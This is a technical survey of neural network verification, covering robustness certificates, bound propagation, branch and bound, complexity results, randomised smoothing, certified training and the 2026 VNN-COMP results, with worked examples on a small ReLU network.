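# Certifying neural networks against natural changes and for safety properties

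## What a robustness certificate proves and how it is computed

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. In the standard case, the network classifies images, the set contains a photograph and all slightly altered copies of it, and the certificate guarantees that the network gives them all the same label. Programs that search for these proofs are called verifiers, and the field is called neural network verification.

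Interest in these proofs grew out of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed too little for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify them. Testing can find such inputs but cannot prove that none exist. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a digit classifier using projected gradient descent, the standard search method, which increases the network's error step by step. They used 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The network still correctly classified the worst image the attack found as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same set of images found one that the network labelled a two. Many defences that withstood the attacks of their day later failed against stronger ones, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness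 via Randomized Smoothing*.

### The statement to be proved

A classifier computes one score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Write f(x) for the class it returns on input x, and S(x) for the perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of x that the certificate covers. The classifier is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The word "local" matters, because the statement concerns one input and a new photograph needs a new proof.

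Most work takes S(x) to be a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of x. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so ε limits the combined change across all pixels. For an image of two pixels, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

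*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, formulates proving robustness as a minimisation problem. For each wrong class, the problem is to find the smallest margin, defined as the right class's score minus the wrong class's, over all inputs in the perturbation set. If the smallest margin is above zero for every wrong class, no input in the set can change the label.

In general, a certificate proves a statement of the form "if the input is in D_in, the output is in D_out", which need not involve images or labels. The pair of conditions is called the specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of a network for aircraft collision avoidance, which turns five measurements of distance, angle and speed into one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the software wrote one rule that the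 network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For this rule, D_in is a range of values for each measurement, and D_out is the other four pieces of advice.

Verifiers accept specifications in a common language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and Gimelli, 2026) gave the language a formal syntax and semantics. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, an input in D_in whose output falls outside D_out, and the property holds if no such input exists. Each problem in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition between verifiers, consists of a VNN-LIB file, a network and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

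### Stable predictions and correct ones

A local robustness certificate proves that a network's prediction stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of an input x, but not that the prediction is correct. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, if the model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. If a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and 60 of those 90 have a certificate at that radius, its certified accuracy is 60%.

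This measure still assumes that everything in S(x) deserves the same label as x. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that this assumption can fail badly. They took a classifier for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% when each pixel may change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for images inside the certified balls that people would read as a different digit. They made some by hand and others with an automated procedure that shifted and rotated a digit of another class to bring it as close as possible to the original. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones, which is no better than chance.

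The certificates were all valid, but the perturbation set was wrong because a change of 0.4 per pixel is large enough to redraw the digit. People changed their label for 88% of the handmade images at radius 0.4 but for only 26% at 0.3, so a larger certified radius is not automatically a better result. A more sophisticated distance measure does not remove the problem, since Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with the true labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

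Ideally, a specification would cover all the inputs a network will receive in use, but for most tasks nobody can define that set mathematically. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute, a collection of small regions around the examples in a dataset, which leaves images outside those regions without a guarantee.

### A small network worked by hand

The main methods of proof are easiest to compare on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

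y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1.

ReLU is a common activation function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain their methods in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* using a network of almost the same shape. The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5, which is true because the maximum of y is 2.

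Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU each lies between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4. For a general layer with weights W and bias b, a box with centre μ and half-width r becomes a box with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as two forward passes (ordinary runs of the network). The bounds are loose because the method treats each neuron's interval separately. In the example, the first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1, so y cannot reach 4.

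Linear bound propagation keeps such links. In place of two numbers per neuron it computes two linear functions of the inputs, one that stays below the neuron's value and one that stays above it. If the argument z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l) lies on or above the ReLU over that whole range. With l = −2 and u = 2 this gives ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons,

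y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3, which is still too high to prove the property. The bound peaks at x₁ = 1, where the real output is 2. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such cases false alarms.

Both methods are sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved. This assumes the network is computed in exact arithmetic; *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) addresses the rounding errors of real hardware. Neither method is complete. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves each property or finds a counterexample, whereas these two methods leave "y is at most 2.5" undecided.

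Branch and bound restores completeness by splitting the problem into parts until the bounds decide the property on each one. The first split is on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If it is negative or zero, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 2. If it is positive, the first ReLU outputs its input unchanged, and the linear bound becomes 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which still reaches 3. This part therefore needs a second split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If the difference is positive, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If it is negative or zero, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. All three parts have the bound 2, which proves the property. The bound is exact because y equals 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. This point would be a counterexample if the property were "y is at most 1.5".

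A verifier can also split the square of possible inputs into smaller squares. With four equal squares, linear bounds give 2.5 on the two where x₁ is positive and 1 on the other two, which is just enough to prove the property. Halving the sides again lowers the largest bound to 2.25. In this example, splitting the inputs further approaches the true maximum without reaching it, while splitting on the signs of the neurons reached it in two steps.

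*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that plain linear bound propagation treats each neuron separately and cannot use the extra condition that a sign cut provides. The example was small enough to work without these conditions, but sign cuts on larger networks need a method that uses them. β-CROWN does this by attaching an adjustable multiplier to each condition, which carries it through the computation. It is a central part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2026 and that processes many parts at once on a graphics processor.

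### Why exact answers are expensive

Two neurons give at most four combinations of signs to consider, and n neurons can give as many as 2ⁿ. Better algorithms usually avoid most of these cases, but probably no algorithm can always do so, because the underlying problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding one would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

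The result goes back to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first solvers built for ReLU networks. The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They consider a network with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, and ask whether some input that meets the input conditions produces an output that meets the output conditions. If the output conditions describe a violation, such an input is a counterexample.

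The proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small groups of neurons compute the logic. For instance, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. But the network also accepts every number between 0 and 1. The 2017 proof used a group of neurons meant to exclude values that are not close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that it fails to exclude some of them. Their replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

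The verification problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because fixing the sign of each ReLU's input leaves a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is the search for a counterexample. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out that deciding the complementary claim made by a certificate, that the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete.

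Approximating the answer is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius. They see this as the field's main obstacle, because it means a method cannot be both fast and tight. These limits apply to the worst case, and real networks are often easier to certify, particularly if their developers trained them to have tight bounds.

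### Certificates without a search

Two other methods avoid looking inside the network neuron by neuron. One of them uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If an input moves by an ℓ2 distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L·r. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·L·r, the worst case being that one falls while the other rises by the same amount. So the label cannot change within

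radius = margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is the gap between the highest score and the next. With a margin of 1.4 and L = 1 the radius is 1.4/1.414, or 0.99. The guarantee is deterministic, and once L is known it costs one forward pass, which Brau and colleagues call the lowest price currently available.

Ordinary training leaves L unknown. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper bound on L, but usually a very loose one, and overestimating L shrinks every certified radius. In the small network above, the constants are √2 for the first layer and √2 for the output, and their product, 2, happens to be exact. Since y is 0 at the centre of the square and no point is further than √2 from there, y can be at most 2√2, about 2.83. This is tighter than the linear bound but still too loose to prove a bound of 2.5. Researchers who rely on Lipschitz certificates mostly build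 networks from layers whose constants they control from the start.

Randomised smoothing gives up certifying the original classifier. It takes a base classifier f and defines a new one, g, by majority vote: g(x) is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ perturbs every pixel of x. Let p be the probability of the winning class. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class everywhere within an ℓ2 radius of

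σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst case for f. Moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the only thing known about f is that it assigned the winning class to at least a share p of the original cloud. An argument from statistical testing shows that the worst classifier consistent with this has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. For that classifier, the winning share falls from Φ(1.28) = 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5), and it reaches one half, where the vote could tip, at r = 0.64. Since f could be this classifier, p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

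In practice p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network and used a cautious lower estimate of p, so that the chance of reporting too large a radius was at most 0.1%. This took 110 seconds per image for a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Larger radii soon require an impractical number of samples. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 4σ. But the theorem assumes nothing about f, so the network can be any size.

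Li and colleagues classify smoothing as probabilistic verification. The randomness comes from the sampled noise, and a correct certificate still covers every input in the ball. A probabilistic guarantee about inputs is weaker because it holds with a stated confidence for inputs drawn from a stated distribution and allows exceptions among them.

The table sets the methods side by side. The worst-case costs, for a network with l layers of w neurons, follow Li and colleagues.

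| Method | Upper bound on y in the example | Proves y ≤ 2.5? | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | No | About two forward passes; grows as l·w² | Deterministic, incomplete |
| Linear bounds | 3 | No | Grows as l·w³ | Deterministic, incomplete |
| Branch and bound | 2 | Yes | Up to 2 to the power l·w | Deterministic, complete |
| Lipschitz constant | 2.83 | No | One forward pass once L is known | Deterministic, incomplete |
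| Randomised smoothing | Does not apply | – | 100,000 forward passes in the 2019 experiments | 99.9% confidence, for the smoothed classifier only |

### What makes a certificate harder to obtain

Difficulty can enter through the perturbation set, the property or the network, and progress on one of them may say little about the others.

The pixel distance between an image and its altered version is a poor guide to how hard the change is to certify against. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, so a norm ball wide enough to contain the rotated image would also contain countless images that no rotation can produce. Yet for a given photograph, the angle alone determines the result. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) uses this fact by adding layers in front of the network that compute the altered image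 from a few parameters, so that an ordinary verifier for norm balls can work on those parameters. Splitting the parameter range into smaller pieces improved the certificates by a further 100 to 300%.

Dividing the perturbation set into smaller parts is practical only when its effective input dimension, the number of quantities that can vary independently within it, is small. This dimension is 784 for ℓ∞ noise on an MNIST image (one for each pixel), at most five for the collision-avoidance network, and one for rotation. Halving the range of every quantity produces four parts in two dimensions, 32 in five and 2⁷⁸⁴ in 784. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) also relates dimension to the difficulty of verification. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, checking every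 region on which the network is linear takes time of about n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. The paper shows that, under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, no method can do substantially better in general.

The same network can be checked against more demanding properties. Keeping one label fixed around one image is among the simplest. Global robustness requires stability around all inputs at once. Any classifier that uses more than one label has boundaries between them, so Cordeiro and colleagues mention versions that tolerate instability near those boundaries. Rules like those for aircraft require someone who can translate safety into numerical limits.

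A network with more neurons has more signs to settle. Unlike ReLU, smooth activation functions such as GELU are not made of straight pieces, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes exact verification as at least as hard for them as for ReLU. Depth can also cancel the advantage of having few inputs. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, provided the number of layers may grow. Their construction encodes a list of true-or-false values in the base-4 digits of the input, and successive layers extract these values one at a time.

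## Pixel noise on small images

Certification is most developed for ℓ∞ noise on small photographs. The usual test sets are CIFAR-10, which has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels showing ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet, which has images of 64 by 64 pixels showing 200 kinds. The usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value of each pixel move up or down by up to two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so a verifier has to split on the signs of neurons rather than on the inputs.

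### How α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds

α,β-CROWN, whose developers work mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, starts from linear bound propagation. The letters in its name refer to two sets of numbers that the program adjusts to improve the bounds.

The αs are slopes. If the input z of a ReLU can be negative or positive, the line αz stays on or below ReLU(z) for every α between 0 and 1. For the two-neuron network from the previous section, setting both slopes to 1 gives the lower bound (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ on the output y, which can fall to −2. Setting both to 0 gives a bound of 0, the true minimum. In a large network the best slopes can't be found by inspection, so the program improves them step by step, following the gradient as in training. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point. As Ladner and colleagues describe,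 the program tunes the bounds on the inner layers together with those on the output.

The βs are multipliers that bring sign conditions into the calculation. Suppose one part of a branch-and-bound search has the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the linear upper bound on some quantity is x₁ + 2x₂. Over the whole square this bound reaches 3, but only at a corner that the condition rules out. Within the part, −(x₁ + x₂) is never negative, so adding β times this expression to the bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1 the bound becomes x₂, which is at most 1, the true maximum of x₁ + 2x₂ within the part.

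The bounds still treat the neurons separately. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 in the two-neuron network, the upper lines allow each neuron an output of 1.5, although the two real outputs never add up to more than 2. Requiring the outputs to sum to at most 2 rules out combinations that the loose bounds permit but the network cannot produce. An inequality that does this is called a cutting plane. α,β-CROWN has two methods that use cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and BICCOS infers them from the branch-and-bound search.

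The program bounds many parts of the search at once on a graphics processor, and it also tries to skip unnecessary parts. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which removes regions that cannot contain a counterexample. It more than halved the running time on proofs that a neural controller is stable.

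Verifying similar images together also saves time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, group images that switch on similar sets of neurons and merge their analyses at an inner layer. If the joint proof fails, their verifier removes the suspect image and continues with the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this method was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the images one by one.

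### Training networks that a verifier can handle

A better verifier does not help much if the network's bounds are very loose. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested a seven-layer convolutional network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, it classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 72.41% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at 2/255. But α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

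Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective. The basic version uses interval bound propagation (IBP). For each training image, IBP computes an interval for every class score over the whole ball. The usual training loss is then computed from the lowest possible score of the right class and the highest possible scores of the others. This loss is never smaller than the loss on the worst image in the ball, so a low value guarantees a low loss on every image in the ball. A training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. The radius starts at zero and increases gradually during training.

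IBP training lowers clean accuracy because interval bounds overestimate the range of outputs a network can produce, and the overestimate grows with depth. Training penalises the network for outputs it could never produce. The network can reduce this penalty only by becoming less sensitive to its input in general, so it loses distinctions that would have helped on unaltered images. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the seven-layer network trained with IBP reaches 67.49% clean accuracy, 21 points below the adversarially trained network, and 55.99% certified accuracy.

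Networks trained on linear bounds consistently perform worse than networks trained on intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. One explanation that Melis and colleagues cite is that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

More recent methods have succeeded by relaxing the requirement that the loss cover the whole ball. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an attacked image. MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

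loss = (1 − w) · (loss on an attacked image) + w · (interval loss).

Neither loss is still a true upper bound on the worst case. This does not weaken the certificates, because the verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained. The weight w controls how much the intervals influence training. When Melis and colleagues lowered it on TinyImageNet in a method of the same form, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once the intervals had too little influence. Their best weight on CIFAR-10 was 0.01 at 2/255 but 0.5 at 8/255, so the larger radius needed much more weight on the component that harms clean accuracy.

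Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, changes the first of the two losses and leaves the interval loss as it was. An adversarially trained network acts as a teacher, and the student is trained to reproduce, from an attacked image, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the unaltered one. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the right class's score and the others grows, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal difference between the student's scores is the logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

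The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, as the papers report them. CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but the student copies the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
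| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

At the small radii the newer methods are much better than IBP on both measures. At 8/255 they have improved clean accuracy by several points, but the best certified accuracy is only 0.56 points above that of plain IBP. (SortNet, a network whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, reaches 40.39% there.)

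AD-CERT's lead over CC-DIST, the other distillation method, is hard to judge. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.40 points higher. But CC-DIST scored only 59.80% in that comparison, against the 64.60% its developer had published, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

### Differences between training runs

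Leads of less than a point could also be due to chance, since training depends on a random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, and stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with five minutes for each. At a radius of 0.007, the networks were certifiably robust on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 points.

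The differences came from the networks themselves. Those with many certificates on the first 50 images also had many on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966 at every radius tested. On a second task, detecting frost in images of the Martian surface, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points and the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Picking the seed with the most certificates on one set of Mars images would therefore be an unreliable way to get many on the next set.

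Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. Each paper's largest gain was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and they conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. That conclusion goes too far, because their networks had only ordinary training, which does nothing to control the bounds. They also measured the spread where it is sure to be large. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a small difference between two networks could change whether many images are certified.

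Certified training seems to be much more stable. Melis and colleagues trained three networks per method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found standard deviations in certified accuracy of 0.15 points for AD-CERT, 0.32 for CC-DIST and 0.90 for MTL-IBP. Three runs are few, but variation of this size is too small to cast doubt on a gain of five points. It does matter for AD-CERT's 0.43-point lead over MTL-IBP in the 8/255 column of the table.

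### The queries that time out

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier's time limit. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results, which became the basis of a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
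|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these used about 35 days of computing time. The timeouts make it impossible to rank the two networks at 2/255. The wide network appears almost six points less robust, but it may only be harder to verify. If every undecided image were robust, the standard network's figure would rise to 72.62% and the wide network's to 74.61%.

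At 8/255, the low figures are due to the networks themselves rather than the verifier's time limit. The verifier left little more than 1% of the images undecided, so even unlimited time could not raise the standard network's certified accuracy above 36.83%. That network misclassifies 43% of the unaltered images, and a counterexample exists for about another 20%.

The standard network's 66.04% at 2/255 is also higher than AD-CERT's 65.08%, although Kaulen used MTL-IBP without a teacher. The comparison is only approximate because Melis and colleagues allowed only 400 seconds for the branch-and-bound stage. Still, two MTL-IBP networks of the same type differ by 1.6 points, which is more than AD-CERT gained over MTL-IBP in the earlier table.

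### The 2026 competition

In 2026, VNN-COMP compared 13 verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost, and ten teams chose a machine with a graphics processor. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, called instances. A benchmark entered this track if at least half the participants voted for it, and the other six benchmarks formed an extended track. A verifier earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scored 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total.

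α,β-CROWN won for the sixth year in a row, with a score of 2,344.0. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,278.6 points. It settled 3,108 instances, compared with 2,679 for PyRAT in third place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines several known techniques, including slope optimisation in the style of α,β-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its creators describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck had or shared the best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older verifier from their university that runs on ordinary processors. It finished eleventh, with 1,378 instances settled.

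Kaulen entered a minimal program, SuperSimple, to show how much the basic techniques can do. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries linear bounds with fixed slopes, followed by optimised ones, and stops if these fail. It never splits a problem into parts. Without a graphics processor, it settled 1,551 instances, almost half of the total. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate techniques help mostly with proofs.

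All these totals depend heavily on how people chose the instances. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and removed every image that plain linear bounds could already certify. On the 200 instances that remained, α,β-CROWN produced 127 proofs and SuperSimple produced none. Both tools would have certified a larger share of a random sample, and the gap between them would have been smaller.

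Challenging Certified Training shows how the selection of queries affects results on a single set of networks. α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of Kaulen's original 60,000 queries. For the competition he picked 60 of them, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. The average time limit was also shorter, at six minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%, and Vibecheck settled 33.

The α,β-CROWN verifier got the top score on all but three of the 24 regular benchmarks. Those three were among the seven that its own team had proposed, so proposing benchmarks does not seem to have given the team an advantage.

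The instance counts also give some benchmarks far more weight than others. Almost a third of the regular instances, 1,080, come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, and SuperSimple settled 823. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share of settled instances falls only from 94% to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls from 46% to 32%.

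## Pixel noise on ImageNet and in billion-parameter networks

The networks in the previous section classify images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet photographs usually enter a classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, and strong ImageNet classifiers have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Branch and bound rarely works at this size. Most ImageNet certificates instead come from a Lipschitz constant or from randomised smoothing, and they cover images within a limited ℓ2 distance of the original.

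### How small an ℓ2 change is

An ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, alters each value by 1/√150,528, or about 0.66 of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The smallest of the usual ℓ2 radii for CIFAR-10, 36/255, gives almost the same change per value, about 0.65 of a step, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. On ImageNet, a radius of 36/255 gives only 0.09 of a step per value.

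If each of d values changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 length of the total change is at most ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate on CIFAR-10 therefore covers every change of up to two steps per value if its radius is at least 111/255. On ImageNet, the same guarantee requires a radius of 3.04, and even one step per value requires 1.52.

### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers usually overestimates the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radii are four times too small. Dividing each layer by 2 reduces the product to 1 but doesn't enlarge the certified radii, because the two layers now shrink every input, and every margin, to a quarter of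 its size.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A stack of them therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth and preserves the size of differences between images. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used them to build networks of up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had 32 million or fewer.

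A LipNeXt network holds a list of features, called channels, for each position in the image. Each block first adds a learned number that marks the position. It then mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position, undoes the mixing and applies a second orthogonal matrix. Finally, it takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. This makes the block non-linear but preserves the length of the feature vector, whereas a ReLU would set the negative values to zero. Hu and colleagues left out attention, the main component of transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

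### Training on the orthogonal manifold

An ordinary training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, and the resulting matrix is no longer orthogonal. Earlier methods kept an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at every step, which is expensive. LipNeXt multiplies the current matrix X by a small rotation:

new X = X · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

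The training program computes A from the gradient and makes it skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the new X is orthogonal too. The update therefore moves X along the orthogonal manifold, which is the set of all orthogonal matrices.

Computing the full exponential at every step would take too long, but large networks train best with small steps, so A is small and the first few terms are enough. LipNeXt measures the size of A by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It stops the series at A² if this size is below 0.05, at A³ if it is below 0.25 and at A⁴ if it is below 1. In two dimensions, where A represents a rotation by angle θ, stopping at A² stretches lengths by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). For θ = 0.03, which is near the limit for the shortest series, the error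 is about one part in ten million.

These errors accumulate over many steps, so the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data). Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 drops from 73.2% to 72.3%. The certificates depend only on the finished weights, so the constant of 1 holds up to rounding if training ends with the correction.

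### Why the convolution becomes a shift

Image networks also have to combine information from neighbouring positions. Many do so with depthwise convolution, which replaces each value in a channel with a weighted sum of nearby values and uses the same small grid of weights, the kernel, everywhere. Hu and colleagues state that such a convolution preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A kernel like this just moves the whole channel sideways, perhaps with its sign reversed. (They assume circular edges, so that values leaving on the right return on the left.)

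Two images that each contain one bright pixel, in different places, are perpendicular when written as lists of numbers. A linear operation that preserves lengths keeps them perpendicular. The convolution turns each bright pixel into a copy of the kernel. If the kernel has several non-zero weights, the pixels can be placed so that the copies overlap only where the last non-zero weight of one lines up with the first non-zero weight of the other. The product of these two weights is not zero, so the copies are not perpendicular and the convolution does not preserve lengths.

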